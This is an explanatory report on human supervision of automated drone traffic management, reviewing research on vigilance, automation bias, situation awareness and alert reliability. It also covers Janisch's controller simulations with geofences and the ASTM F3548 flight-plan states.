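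Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a drone is using more battery power than expected, and the planner keeps shortening its route in response. The supervisor sees a series of successful reroutes until no feasible route remains. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor themselves for unusual trends.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training. Kathy Abbott of the FAA gave a similar example in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), the record of a workshop on drones. When the US Navy tried to make its littoral combat ships more autonomous, it found that it needed more staff than expected, and more senior staff.

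In her paper, Bainbridge supports her argument with other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own. She also combines several problems that have different causes.

### Four separate mechanisms

Vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention, declines with time when little happens. Citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an audible automatic alarm has to detect rare abnormalities, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A busy UTM display changes constantly, so the half-hour figure can't be directly adopted as a shift length, but a quiet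 night with three drones in the air is close to the situation Bainbridge describes.

Over-reliance, the automation bias mentioned in the AI Act, can affect even a supervisor who is wide awake. It includes failing to look because the automation has raised no alarm, and a long record of good performance encourages it. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the working aid than without it (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about once in 100 experiments). When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse than with no aid, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The controllers always used the unreliable aid last, so practice may have masked some of the harm. These results are consistent with over-reliance but do not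 prove it. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier driving research as mixed, with drivers looking away from the road much more in some studies of partial automation but not in others.

A supervisor can also be alert and sceptical but still not understand the traffic, because someone who has made none of the decisions has had less reason to work out what is going on. This is called a loss of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris tested it in 1995 by comparing several degrees of automation in a single task. Awareness fell as automation increased, with a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfectly consistent fall. Participants' performance after they had to take the task back fell just as consistently. Their reported workload did not change, so asking supervisors how busy they feel might not reveal the problem.

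Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a valid concept. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) is partly a reply to two of them, de Winter and Eisma. It cites Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. Among the studies with objective measures of awareness, 89% found that the measures predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46 squared is 0.21). This makes awareness worth measuring, but a supervisor with a good score could still perform badly.

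About 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents that Gawron collected in 2019 involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. A list of accidents leaves out the occasions when a crew noticed the problem in time, so it can't show how often monitoring fails.

Skill decay is the slowest of the four and the hardest to notice during normal work. A supervisor may spot a fault at once, understand it fully and still be clumsy at fixing it. Bainbridge cites evidence comparing experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but it does not follow anyone as they lose their skill, and she gives no rate of decline. A UTM company therefore cannot use it to decide whether supervisors should practise weekly or twice a year. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, a simulator. For UTM a simulator seems the only realistic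 choice, since the drones accept few manual commands and practising on live traffic would add risk.

These problems need different remedies. Rest breaks help supervisors stay vigilant, but they do not help a supervisor who has stopped checking because the software has always been right. Simulator practice maintains skill, but it does not keep a supervisor aware of current traffic.

### Grading automation function by function

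The EASA scale described earlier assigns a single level of automation to a whole system. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function can have its own level of automation. The levels for deciding, for example, range from software that offers a person several options to software that chooses alone.

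A UTM rerouting service could be set up in many ways under this model. The table gives two possibilities for each function.

| Function | Less automation | More automation | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A supervisor asks the tower where the helicopter is | Software collects and merges position data | The helicopter's position is out of date |
| Analysing it | The supervisor judges whether paths will cross | Software predicts the closest point of approach | The software assumes a straight flight and the helicopter turns |
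| Deciding | The supervisor picks one of three detours | Software picks a detour for every drone | The detour wastes so much battery that the drone cannot reach its destination |
| Acting | The supervisor sends the new route | Software sends it automatically | One drone never receives the route |

The service that Zou studies is highly automated in all four functions, and its supervisor monitors the result. Another provider might fully automate the first two functions and leave the detours to a person. The two supervisors could see the same map but would do very different work.

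The model's main criteria for choosing between such designs are their effects on people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Designers then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong decision would be. These criteria can conflict. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to approve each of twelve detours, the last drone waits two minutes, by which time the helicopter may have arrived. Approving every detour keeps the supervisor involved, but is practical only when few drones need to move or there is plenty of warning.

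An experiment with pilots suggests that leaving the final decision to a person can help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets under partial automation, while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. Tracking was also better in both automated conditions than under manual control. Releasing a weapon is a single decision, though, and a supervisor who has to approve dozens of routes an hour might start approving them without looking.

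### Gains in routine work and losses in failures

More automation may improve performance on ordinary days but worsen it when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title). The degree was higher if the automation did more within one of the four functions or extended to a later one.

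Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how consistently the results rose or fell as automation increased.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
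| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The experiments behind the averages disagreed considerably. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Rank correlations measure only how consistent a change was, so a value of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse.

The steepest losses came when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared designs before and after that change, the correlation for performance after a takeover was −0.90. For UTM, this would suggest that supervisors stay readier to take over when software only predicts a conflict than when it also selects the detour. But the figure is fragile, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a takeover, and the same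 three researchers ran both. The idea is still plausible and worth testing.

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Students who have just learned a task have little skill to lose and lack the habits professionals use to keep track of a system they know well. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how automation affects a trained UTM supervisor.

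### The challenge from a nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning argued in 2018 that complex systems are too unpredictable for designers to deduce human performance from the level of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment with professional nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Eight crews worked through emergency scenarios with software that guided them through operating procedures. The software had four settings, from manual to highly automated. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to find a way to deal with it.

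More automation made no reliable difference to how quickly or how well the crews coped, and it improved their situation awareness, as the researchers measured it. But the operators said that the more automated settings left them further out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to the performance results and concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

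Wickens and colleagues raised five objections of varying strength. Their doubt about the sample size has the clearest answer. Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed) to 0.94, and still found no reliable effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). The objection about situation awareness is harder to dismiss. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure has been properly validated for this kind of work and that stopping a simulation to ask questions disrupts it. This is a fair defence of their choice, but it leaves us unsure what the crews knew at the time.

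The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only half of the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight because they agreed with the lumberjack model. Repetition may have made the fault less surprising, although some crews still failed to find the solution or reuse it.

The most important disagreement for UTM is over what counts as an automation failure. Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed, not the procedure software, and say a proper test needs software that stops working or gives wrong advice. Jamieson and Skraaning think this is too narrow. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use three aviation safety events to argue that automation can also fail through its sensors, its hidden modes or its interaction with other equipment. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), Van Paassen,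 Landman and colleagues propose a complementary classification and add that operators care mainly about whether they have lost a function they were relying on.

The broader view suits UTM better. Suppose a helicopter is flying at 120 knots and its position data arrive 40 seconds late. The planner then places it about 2.5 kilometres behind its true position and may route a drone across its path. An engineer might report no software fault, because the planner worked as designed. That makes no difference to the supervisor, because the route is dangerous but looks normal on the screen.

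Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), while Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open for complex work. One nuclear experiment with a disputed measure is not enough to overturn the earlier findings, but those findings come largely from students and simple tasks. At the National Academies workshop, Endsley argued that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and to take over when necessary. It would be prudent to design UTM on that assumption. Trials in which UTM software fails are needed to measure how large the effect is for trained UTM supervisors and whether more transparent software reduces it.

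### When only one alert in eleven is real

If people can't watch continuously, an alarm has to call them. Even a very accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if the danger it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 encounters between a drone and another aircraft is dangerous. An alert catches 99% of the dangerous encounters, but it also sounds for 1% of the safe ones. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real UTM service. Over 100,000 encounters they give:

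| | Alert sounds | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous encounters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe encounters | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, which is about 9%, or one in eleven. The general formula is:

share of real alerts = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of encounters that are dangerous, d is the proportion of dangerous encounters that set off the alert, and f is the proportion of safe encounters that set it off.

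The alert is still valuable, because the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000 before it sounds and about 1 in 11 afterwards. A supervisor who can check the map in a few seconds should do so at every alert. Landing the drone every time would be a poor policy, because about ten landings out of eleven would be unnecessary and each one carries some risk.

The supervisor sees only one alert after another, not these averages. If the alerts are independent, there is a 39% chance that any given ten in a row will all be false. After such a run, a supervisor could reasonably finish another task before checking the next alert, and the delay does no harm until an alert is real. At 30 seconds per alert, the supervisor also spends about five and a half minutes on checks for each real danger, and may be busy with a false alert when the real one sounds.

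Only one of the 98,902 encounters without an alert is dangerous, so a supervisor who never checks them will almost never miss a dangerous one. Supervisors can therefore learn to rely on the alarm's silence even as they learn to respond slowly to its alerts.

Catching more dangerous encounters barely changes the proportion of alerts that are real. Even if the alarm caught all of them, only about 9% of alerts would be real. Reducing false alerts from 1% of safe encounters to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 50%. But designers often do this by making the alarm less sensitive, which makes it miss more dangerous encounters or sound later.

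As dangerous encounters become rarer, a larger share of alerts are false. If better flight planning cut dangerous encounters to 1 in 10,000, and the alarm still had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, only about 1% of alerts would be real. A UTM provider therefore cannot work out from a supplier's detection and false alarm rates alone how often its supervisors will see a real alert. It also needs to know how common dangerous encounters are in its own airspace.

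## Choosing who supervises and how they can intervene

An alert helps only if somebody is free to act on it. Near an airport, the tower controller is the obvious candidate, because they manage the low airspace around the runway, where drones and crewed aircraft are most likely to meet. But tower controllers are busy, and they rely largely on looking out of the window, so they will not see most small drones.

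In *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a doctoral dissertation at TU Delft, Janisch (2026) tested this arrangement in three simulations with licensed controllers. Janisch started with the idea that a well-designed display could let one person look after both kinds of traffic, but ended by suggesting that two people might do it better.

The dissertation depends on a distinction between segregation and separation. Segregation keeps drones and crewed aircraft in different volumes of airspace, so a controller has to watch the boundary between them. Separation keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart within the same volume, so a controller has to watch every pair that might meet.

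### From goals and limits to a display

Before designing a screen, Janisch mapped what the traffic system has to achieve and what limits it, without yet deciding whether a person or a computer would do each task. This method, called work domain analysis, produces a diagram with five levels. The system's purposes, such as safety and efficiency, are at the top, followed by its principles, processes, components and physical objects. Lines between levels show which lower elements serve which higher ones.

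Most elements of the diagram applied equally to crewed aircraft and drones. The exceptions included battery energy, geofences and the demands of each drone's mission, all of which would be new to a tower controller. Battery charge, for example, limits how long a detour a drone can fly. A controller who closes an area without knowing a drone's charge may expect the drone to fly around the area when it can only wait or land.

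The mission matters in the same way. A drone carrying samples between two hospitals can usually take another route. A drone inspecting a railway has to stay close to the track, so closing a short stretch of the line may end its flight. An ordinary radar screen would not show this difference, because both drones would appear as moving dots.

Janisch therefore put these limits on the map. When a controller selects a drone, the screen shows its planned route and two regions around it. The inner region shows how much endurance the drone has left for rerouting, and the outer region shows how far it can deviate on the way to its destination. If closed areas block every route within the outer region, the drone circles in place and an exclamation mark appears above it. An information strip gives the delay in minutes. Designers call this approach ecological interface design, a form of domain transparency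 that displays the limits of the environment so that users do not have to remember them or work them out.

### Closing an area or instructing one drone

In the first simulation, controllers could intervene only by switching geofences on and off. An active geofence closes an area to every drone. The UTM software reroutes drones that were going to enter it and directs those already inside to leave. Later versions also let controllers command individual drones, for example to take another route, orbit or land.

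Controllers gave both kinds of instruction on screen rather than by voice. Janisch cites NASA research on air taxis in which talking to operators contributed to controllers' high workload.

With a geofence, the controller closes airspace and the UTM system manages the drones, which is the usual division of responsibility in dynamic airspace reconfiguration. If the closed area is large enough, the controller does not need to judge how close any drone will come to an aircraft.

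A controller who directly commands a drone to orbit has to judge whether its position is safe, watch that it stays there and remember to release it. In effect, the controller is now separating that drone from the crewed traffic. The U-space regulation does not provide for controllers giving drones such commands, but Janisch included them as a safeguard in case drones behave unexpectedly.

It is less clear who would be responsible if the order caused a problem. An orbiting drone uses battery power that its operator had planned for the flight, and it may block a route that the UTM software has given to another drone. Janisch raises this question without settling it. A real system would at least need to record who gave the order and tell the drone's operator that it came from the tower.

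The three simulations gave controllers different tools and different jobs, which limits how far we can compare their results.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Rotterdam | Valencia | Rotterdam |
| Participants | Nine controllers, five of them active in towers | Two tower controllers, licensed but not active | Ten controllers, six of them active in towers |
| Crewed aircraft | Visible, but not under the participant's control | Under the participant's control, by voice | Visible, but not under the participant's control |
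| Drones in each run | Number doubled in the busiest scenario | 184 to 186 | 20 to 22 |
| Means of intervention | Geofences | Geofences; reroute, orbit and land commands | Faster geofence tools; orbit, divert and land commands |
| Minimum distance between drone and aircraft | 600 metres horizontally | 1,000 metres horizontally, 500 feet vertically | 1,000 metres horizontally; for half the group, also 500 feet vertically |

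No official minimum distance exists between small drones and crewed aircraft. Janisch took the 600 metres from earlier research on how far apart they should stay, so a "loss of separation" in these simulations is a breach of an experimental limit, not necessarily a near-collision.

### Nine controllers with only geofences

The participants in the first simulation worked from home in a web browser because of the pandemic. A grid covered Rotterdam's control zone, and participants clicked on squares to open or close them. The drones found their own way around closed squares using A*, a common graph-search algorithm. Participants had to keep drones away from crewed aircraft while delaying the drones, especially the high-priority ones, as little as possible. If they did nothing, every aircraft and drone would run into a conflict.

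Each participant completed eight five-minute runs, doing each of four traffic scenarios once with squares one nautical mile (1.9 kilometres) wide and once with squares one kilometre wide. The scenarios were airliners, small aircraft flying visually, an emergency helicopter with some other traffic, and a combination of all three with twice as many aircraft and drones.

Janisch intended the geofences to protect the paths of crewed aircraft. Most participants instead used them to steer individual drones, for example by closing a square in front of a slow drone so that it would pass behind a faster aircraft. Controllers often steer crewed aircraft by giving pilots a heading, which they call vectoring. But a geofence only specifies where a drone may not go, and the software's detour was not always the one the controller had in mind.

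Some participants closed so many squares around a drone that it had no route left and had to circle. They did this because they knew the original closure would last only a minute or two, while the software treated every closure as indefinite and would have sent the drone on a long detour. Circling saved that drone time, but the extra closures applied to all the other drones too, and some of them had to take long detours. In some cases, a geofence meant for one drone pushed another into a new conflict with a crewed aircraft.

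The trick might have been unnecessary if the software had included how long each closure would last. Janisch recommends adding this information and geofences that apply only to chosen drones.

Participants lost separation nine times in the 72 runs, or about once every 40 minutes of simulated traffic. More than half of these losses involved emergency helicopters, which fly low and do not follow the published routes. The display did not warn of conflicts, so participants had to work out where a helicopter and a drone would meet. Participants who took a less cautious approach had most of the losses.

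Smaller squares reduced the average distance between drones and aircraft in all four scenarios (p = 0.012 in each). One possible reason is that when an aircraft flies through the middle of a one-kilometre square, a drone at the edge is only 500 metres away, which is less than the 600-metre minimum. A controller using the smaller grid therefore had to close neighbouring squares as well. In a one-nautical-mile square, the edge is about 926 metres from the middle. Closing a single square of either size would not have been enough for the 1,000-metre minimum in the later simulations.

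Smaller squares did not reliably shorten the drones' flights either. The effect on flight time was positive, negative or negligible depending on the scenario, and was statistically significant only in the helicopter scenario. Janisch used mouse activity to measure how much participants had to do. Grid size did not significantly affect how often they clicked on geofences, but with small squares they dragged the map and selected aircraft significantly more in two of the four scenarios, including the busiest.

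In *Ecological Collaborative Interface for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Traffic Management and Tower Control* (Janisch, van Aken and Borst, 2022), participants wanted more control over drones than the designers had expected. Most participants in a later study by Zou and Borst also preferred direct control to geofences. But participants in the 2022 simulation had no other tasks, and they said that steering drones one by one might not be sustainable alongside normal tower work.

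### Two controllers doing both jobs in Valencia

The second simulation was part of AURA, a SESAR project on connecting UTM with air traffic control. AURA created a new air traffic control role, the dynamic airspace reconfiguration manager, who moves the boundary between drone airspace and crewed airspace as demand changes. For airport control zones, AURA proposed that the tower controller take on this role, assuming that automation and an integrated display would keep the combined workload manageable.

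Two tower controllers tested this proposal in Madrid, on a simulation of Valencia's airport, taking turns in the tower and approach positions. One pilot flew all the crewed aircraft and another looked after the drone fleet. The tower participant spoke to the crewed aircraft by radio and managed the drones on screen. The simulation had no view from the tower, so the participant also sorted paper strips with flight details, which made them look away from the radar as a real controller would.

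Each run lasted 75 minutes and included 20 to 34 crewed flights. The blocks of airspace followed the usual routes of crewed aircraft. Two corridors near the ends of the runway let high-priority drones cross between the city and an industrial area on the other side.

In the early runs, the controllers often closed a corridor and then told the approaching drones to orbit or take a particular route. They knew the corridor would soon reopen and did not want the software to send the drones a long way around. Janisch calls this the active strategy, in which controllers direct individual drones much as they would crewed aircraft.

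In later runs, and when crewed traffic was heavy, the controllers moved towards what they called "activate and forget". They closed a corridor or a helicopter landing site before the aircraft arrived and let the software handle the drones. This passive strategy needs less attention at the moment of closure, but the controller has to plan further ahead because the drones need time to leave.

One participant said it was easy to forget about the drones when there was a lot of crewed traffic. A controller who forgot to close an area in time had to reroute drones by hand at the busiest moment. Controllers also rerouted drones by hand when the simulated UTM system failed to clear them out of a closed helicopter landing site. The passive strategy therefore still requires someone to check that the area is empty.

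Both participants preferred the passive strategy because it took less effort. They also thought the display should offer only strictly necessary tools, because having more tempted them to interfere with the UTM system's decisions. They never used the land command, even in emergencies, and ignored the window that warned when a drone was within two minutes of entering crewed airspace. A controller can therefore manage traffic without using an alert that is on the screen, but we can't tell from this whether the warnings were useful.

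Most of the blocks stayed unused. The drones flew below about 120 metres, and most crewed aircraft stayed above that height except near the runway and at helicopter landing sites. The height limit was the main thing keeping them apart, and nobody had to supervise it minute by minute. The controllers also suggested reconfiguring the airspace on a schedule, with drones allowed closer to the runway in quiet hours and kept away when many airliners were due.

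With only two participants, Janisch ran no statistical analysis and treated the results as observations of how controllers might work. The simulator may also have encouraged the active strategy. The UTM software took a few seconds to calculate new routes, and the controllers, who already knew what they wanted, were faster. They might have intervened less with a quicker planner that showed its planned routes.

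### Ten controllers with a conflict detector

Janisch, Wen and colleagues returned to Rotterdam with ten volunteers from four European countries in *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation* (2024). The new display dealt with several earlier complaints. Participants could close many squares by painting over them with the mouse, or close every square along an aircraft's projected path with one click. They could also directly command a drone to orbit, divert to the nearest landing site or land immediately.

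The display also predicted conflicts. For each square, the software calculated when a drone and a crewed aircraft would be inside it, and turned the square red if the two periods overlapped. Clicking on the square showed which aircraft were involved. The tool ignored height, so a square could turn red even if the crewed aircraft would pass far above the drone. Participants had to work out for themselves how to resolve a conflict.

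Janisch also made the drones behave more realistically. A different search algorithm, Theta*, gave them straighter routes. Surveillance drones had to stay within a narrow corridor, and if a geofence blocked it, they waited outside. Wind slowed some drones and drained their batteries. The drones averaged about 24 knots (12 metres per second), so one flying straight into the strongest simulated wind, also 12 metres per second, would have made almost no progress. Drones that met excessive wind or reached the limit of their endurance automatically headed for an alternative landing site.

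Each participant handled three scenarios with five crewed aircraft in each. To find out whether ignoring height would make the job easier, Janisch had half the participants consider only the horizontal minimum of 1,000 metres and the other half also consider a vertical minimum of 500 feet. An aircraft at 1,000 feet is 600 feet above a drone at its 400-foot ceiling, which satisfies the vertical minimum, but a controller who ignores height still has to move the drone out of the way. Ignoring height is simpler and protects against errors in predicted height, but it interrupts drone flights that would have been safe.

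The conflict detector helped participants notice problems, but they could not always solve them. Several losses of separation occurred, and participants who used the active strategy struggled most. This differs from the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, because participants had the conflict marked in red and little else to attend to. A better alarm would not have been enough, because they also needed a reliable way to find a safe route once warned, which their tools did not always provide.

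Janisch gives several reasons. The UTM system's rerouting was hard to predict, and opening and closing areas did not fit the way controllers normally manage traffic. Opening and closing areas was also poorly suited to conflicts that were already close, because a geofence may force several drones to change course at once when the controller wants a specific action from one drone.

### Why closing larger areas appeared safer

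Janisch judged that, across the three simulations, the passive strategy was the safest overall and the active one worked best as a last resort.

Suppose an emergency helicopter is about to leave Rotterdam and its path crosses an area with six drones. Under the passive strategy, the controller closes the whole path early and the software moves all six, including any the controller has not noticed. If the helicopter flies slightly off its expected track, it probably stays within the closed area. Under the active strategy, the controller has to find each drone, predict where it will meet the helicopter, choose an instruction and check the result, while the other drones keep flying.

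The number of possible encounters also grows quickly. Twenty drones and five aircraft make 100 pairs, although only a few will ever come close. Closing areas lets a controller think about five aircraft paths instead.

The passive strategy delays drones that were never in danger and may end the flights of those with little battery left or a narrow corridor to stay in. It also works only if the drones have time to leave. If the helicopter is seconds away and one drone is still in front of it, closing the area again achieves nothing. A command to that drone is then more direct, and its effect is easier to predict.

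The comparison also calls for caution because participants chose their own strategies. More careful controllers may have preferred to close large areas. Controllers also often turned to direct commands after something had gone wrong, such as a late closure or a drone that failed to leave, so the conflicts in which they used the active strategy would have been harder from the start. To find out which strategy is safer, an experiment would have to assign controllers to one or the other and give them the same conflicts with the same warning time.

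For now, a sensible default would be to close areas early and keep individual commands for emergencies. Closed areas should also have buffers that include the minimum distance. Janisch proposes such buffers so that controllers would not have to measure each drone's distance from the edge of a geofence.

### One person or two

Janisch suggests that giving tower control and airspace reconfiguration to two different people could relieve the human performance problems seen in the simulations. This is plausible, but none of the three simulations compared one person with two.

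Only the Valencia simulation had controllers handle both crewed aircraft and drones. It gives limited support to the suggestion of splitting these roles, as one of its two controllers found it easy to forget the drones when crewed traffic was heavy. Participants in the two Rotterdam simulations did not control crewed aircraft, so they were in effect already dedicated drone supervisors, and they still lost separation. A second person would have more time to watch the drones but would face the same unpredictable detours and awkward tools. Splitting the roles without fixing these would probably leave some of the problem in place.

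The simulated UTM system's simplifications make the results harder to apply to real services and could bias them in either direction. The system never moved a drone away from a crewed aircraft automatically, unlike the routing services that Zou studies, whose supervisors might have far fewer conflicts to solve. But the drones in the third simulation obeyed new restrictions instantly, while in a real U-space a restriction has to pass through the service provider and often the drone operator. The participants also had no radio calls to answer in the Rotterdam simulations, and five-minute runs are too short to test how well someone monitors drones at the end of a long shift.

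A second role would also create work. When a helicopter pilot asks the tower for permission to take off, the tower controller would have to tell the drone supervisor where the helicopter is going, wait for the drones to leave, and get confirmation before clearing the helicopter. If each person assumes the other has closed the area, it stays open to drones. Even a 20-second exchange matters, because a helicopter at 120 knots covers about 1.2 kilometres in that time, which is more than the horizontal minimum in the third simulation. Participants in the Rotterdam simulations learned about arrivals and departures from text messages, so those results don't include the time and effort of getting this information from a busy colleague.

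SESAR has studied a similar division of work among controllers of crewed aircraft. In its flight-centric concept, each controller handles particular flights instead of everything in one sector, so several controllers work in the same airspace. According to Janisch, real-time simulations showed this was feasible, especially with low to medium traffic. But the controllers asked for more automated help with conflicts and for clear procedures on who should resolve each one. A tower controller and a drone supervisor would need equally clear procedures, and they would also be managing two kinds of traffic under different rules.

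For example, Janisch's concept gives crewed aircraft priority even over medical drones. Yet most participants in the first simulation said they would have put high-priority drones ahead of small aircraft flying visually, if they had been able to control those aircraft. One person can settle such a case alone, though not always correctly, but two people who apply different priorities might each expect the other's traffic to give way.

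An industry view published by CANSO, which represents air navigation service providers, warns that routine drone management would increase safety risk by adding to tower controllers' workload. It proposes that controllers intervene only in exceptional cases, with a single action that closes an area and makes every drone land or leave. That would suit the passive strategy, but it assumes that the drones will leave, and in Valencia they sometimes did not.

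The most promising division of work may therefore be for a dedicated supervisor to handle routine closures, check that drones have left and deal with individual drones that misbehave, while the tower controller keeps one emergency control that immediately closes a prepared area. The supervisor's screen should show that closure at once, and the tower's screen should show whether any drone remains inside. The two would need only a small set of prepared areas with agreed names. Drawing on SESAR's work on sharing airspace between civil and military traffic, Janisch notes that having many possible configurations brings its own risks.

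This arrangement would also affect who can employ the supervisor. European law requires a closure order to come from the air traffic control unit, but does not say who in the unit should give it. A supervisor who works for a service provider could therefore watch the drones and ask for a closure, but not order one. Employing the supervisor within the control unit would remove the need to ask, but it would mean paying for another post at every airport that needs one, including small airports where few drones fly at night.

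Nobody has shown that this division works better than a single tower controller with good tools. A fair test would use the same traffic for both arrangements, with live radio calls, delayed drone responses and a few drones that ignore a closure. It would measure the time between a helicopter's request and a clear path, the number of losses of separation, and how much attention the tower controller has left for crewed aircraft.

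## Alerts, contingencies and how many drones one person can supervise

In a federated system, staff at drone companies and service providers cannot close airspace as a controller can. They rely on messages from other organisations to learn that someone else's drone has become a hazard. The number of drones one person can supervise depends largely on how often drones and messages need attention and how long each case takes.

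### Flight volumes and plan states

Service providers need a common format for exchanging flight plans. ASTM, an international standards organisation, provides one in its *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548, 2021). The standard applies where a regulator requires it or the drone companies in a region agree to use it.

Under F3548, a flight plan consists of one or more blocks of airspace, each with a start time (the earliest the drone might enter) and an end time (the latest it might leave). Two plans conflict if a block from one shares at least one point with a block from the other and the two blocks' times overlap.

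A medical drone flying at 15 metres per second crosses a one-kilometre block in about 67 seconds. If its takeoff might slip by two minutes, the plan has to reserve the block for just over three minutes, though the drone uses it for only about a third of that time. Larger blocks and longer reservations keep other drones out of usable airspace, but with tighter ones, a gust of wind or a late departure is more likely to set off an alert. ASTM intends companies to make the blocks no larger than the target level of safety requires.

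Providers find each other's plans through a shared directory, which stores each plan's approximate location and its provider's contact details. Because the directory uses a coarse map, it always finds a real overlap but sometimes also lists plans that are only close. The provider's software then requests the details and compares the plans precisely. If the regulator forbids conflicts between flights of equal priority, the plan that came first takes precedence. ASTM standardises how providers detect conflicts but lets them decide how to resolve them.

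Every plan is in one of five states:

- Accepted: the provider has compared the plan with others nearby and found no forbidden conflict.
- Activated: the plan is in use, and the drone should stay inside it.
- Nonconforming: the drone has left its planned airspace, or its position reports have stopped for too long.
- Contingent: the drone has been nonconforming for longer than a set limit.
- Ended: the flight is over.

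A nonconforming flight can return to the activated state if its plan has no forbidden conflicts, but a contingent flight cannot, even if the drone gets back inside its original airspace. A supervisor at the drone company who wants to save the original plan therefore has to act before the time limit expires, so a countdown on the screen would help.

### When a drone leaves its volume or loses its link

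If a drone strays from its planned airspace while its position reports keep arriving, the provider's software can detect this by comparing the reports with the plan. It marks the flight as nonconforming and adds new blocks of airspace where the drone will probably go. The blocks follow a specific route if the provider knows it and otherwise cover a broader area. The software then notifies other providers with plans nearby.

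Those providers may ask for the stray drone's position only while it is nonconforming or contingent. During a normal flight, this exchange gives a supervisor at another company the drone's reserved airspace but not its position within it. The supervisor may have another source of live positions, such as Europe's network identification service, but would have to match those positions to the reserved airspace.

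The software also marks a flight as nonconforming when a lost link stops its position reports for a set time, although the drone may still be exactly on its route. Unlike a connected drone that has gone off course, a drone with no link can't receive a command to turn back or land, so the supervisor has to know what its lost-link procedure will make it do and warn anyone in the way. Other companies may be unable to get its position, because the failed link was the source of the data.

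A screen that shows only the word "nonconforming" leaves the supervisor to work out what has happened. Showing the age of the last position report would help. At 15 metres per second, a drone whose last report is 30 seconds old could be 450 metres from the point on the map.

The design also makes a more confusing failure possible, although this is an inference and not a recorded incident. A drone may report normally to its own company while the connection between the company and the provider fails. The company's supervisor then sees a normal flight, while to everyone else the drone appears to be missing. A phone call could clear this up quickly if each supervisor knew whom to call.

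ASTM does not specify what form an alert should take. An alert may be a symbol on a map, a text message, an email or a signal to the company's software, so a company can comply even if no person sees it. A provider can also offer conflict detection without conformance monitoring. Drone companies may use their own monitoring methods if the authority approves them. For example, a person watching a drone inside an electricity pylon, where the structure blocks radio signals, could report by hand whether the drone is keeping to its plan.

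The standard excludes steering two drones apart once one has strayed, leaving that to onboard equipment or to people. ASTM estimates that separating flight plans before takeoff makes a collision between participating drones roughly 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends heavily on how many drone companies take part and how often flights deviate from their plans.

For this reason, F3548 also includes a service that checks each company's record over time. A gust may push a drone out of its airspace once, but if a company's drones keep leaving theirs, its planners may be drawing the blocks too small or overestimating how accurately the drones fly. A supervisor dealing with one alert at a time could easily miss this pattern.

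### Too many messages in NASA's flight tests

NASA tested earlier prototypes of this kind of data exchange with real drones and crews. *Human-system interaction issues and proposed solutions to promote successful maturation* (Wolter, Martin and Jobe, 2020) reviews four rounds of these tests from 2016 to 2019, using 636 survey responses, 64 group discussions and observations of more than 180 flight sessions. The early tests took place in open country. In the last round, held in cities in Texas and Nevada, 17 crews used software from seven providers to manage 14 real and 30 simulated drones.

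As the airspace became busier, crews received more messages than they could use. These covered their own and other people's flights, conflicts, restrictions, emergencies and negotiations, in which one party asks another to change its plan or accept an overlap. One participant in the city tests reported more than 80 negotiations. Handling 80 would take a person 20 minutes at 15 seconds each.

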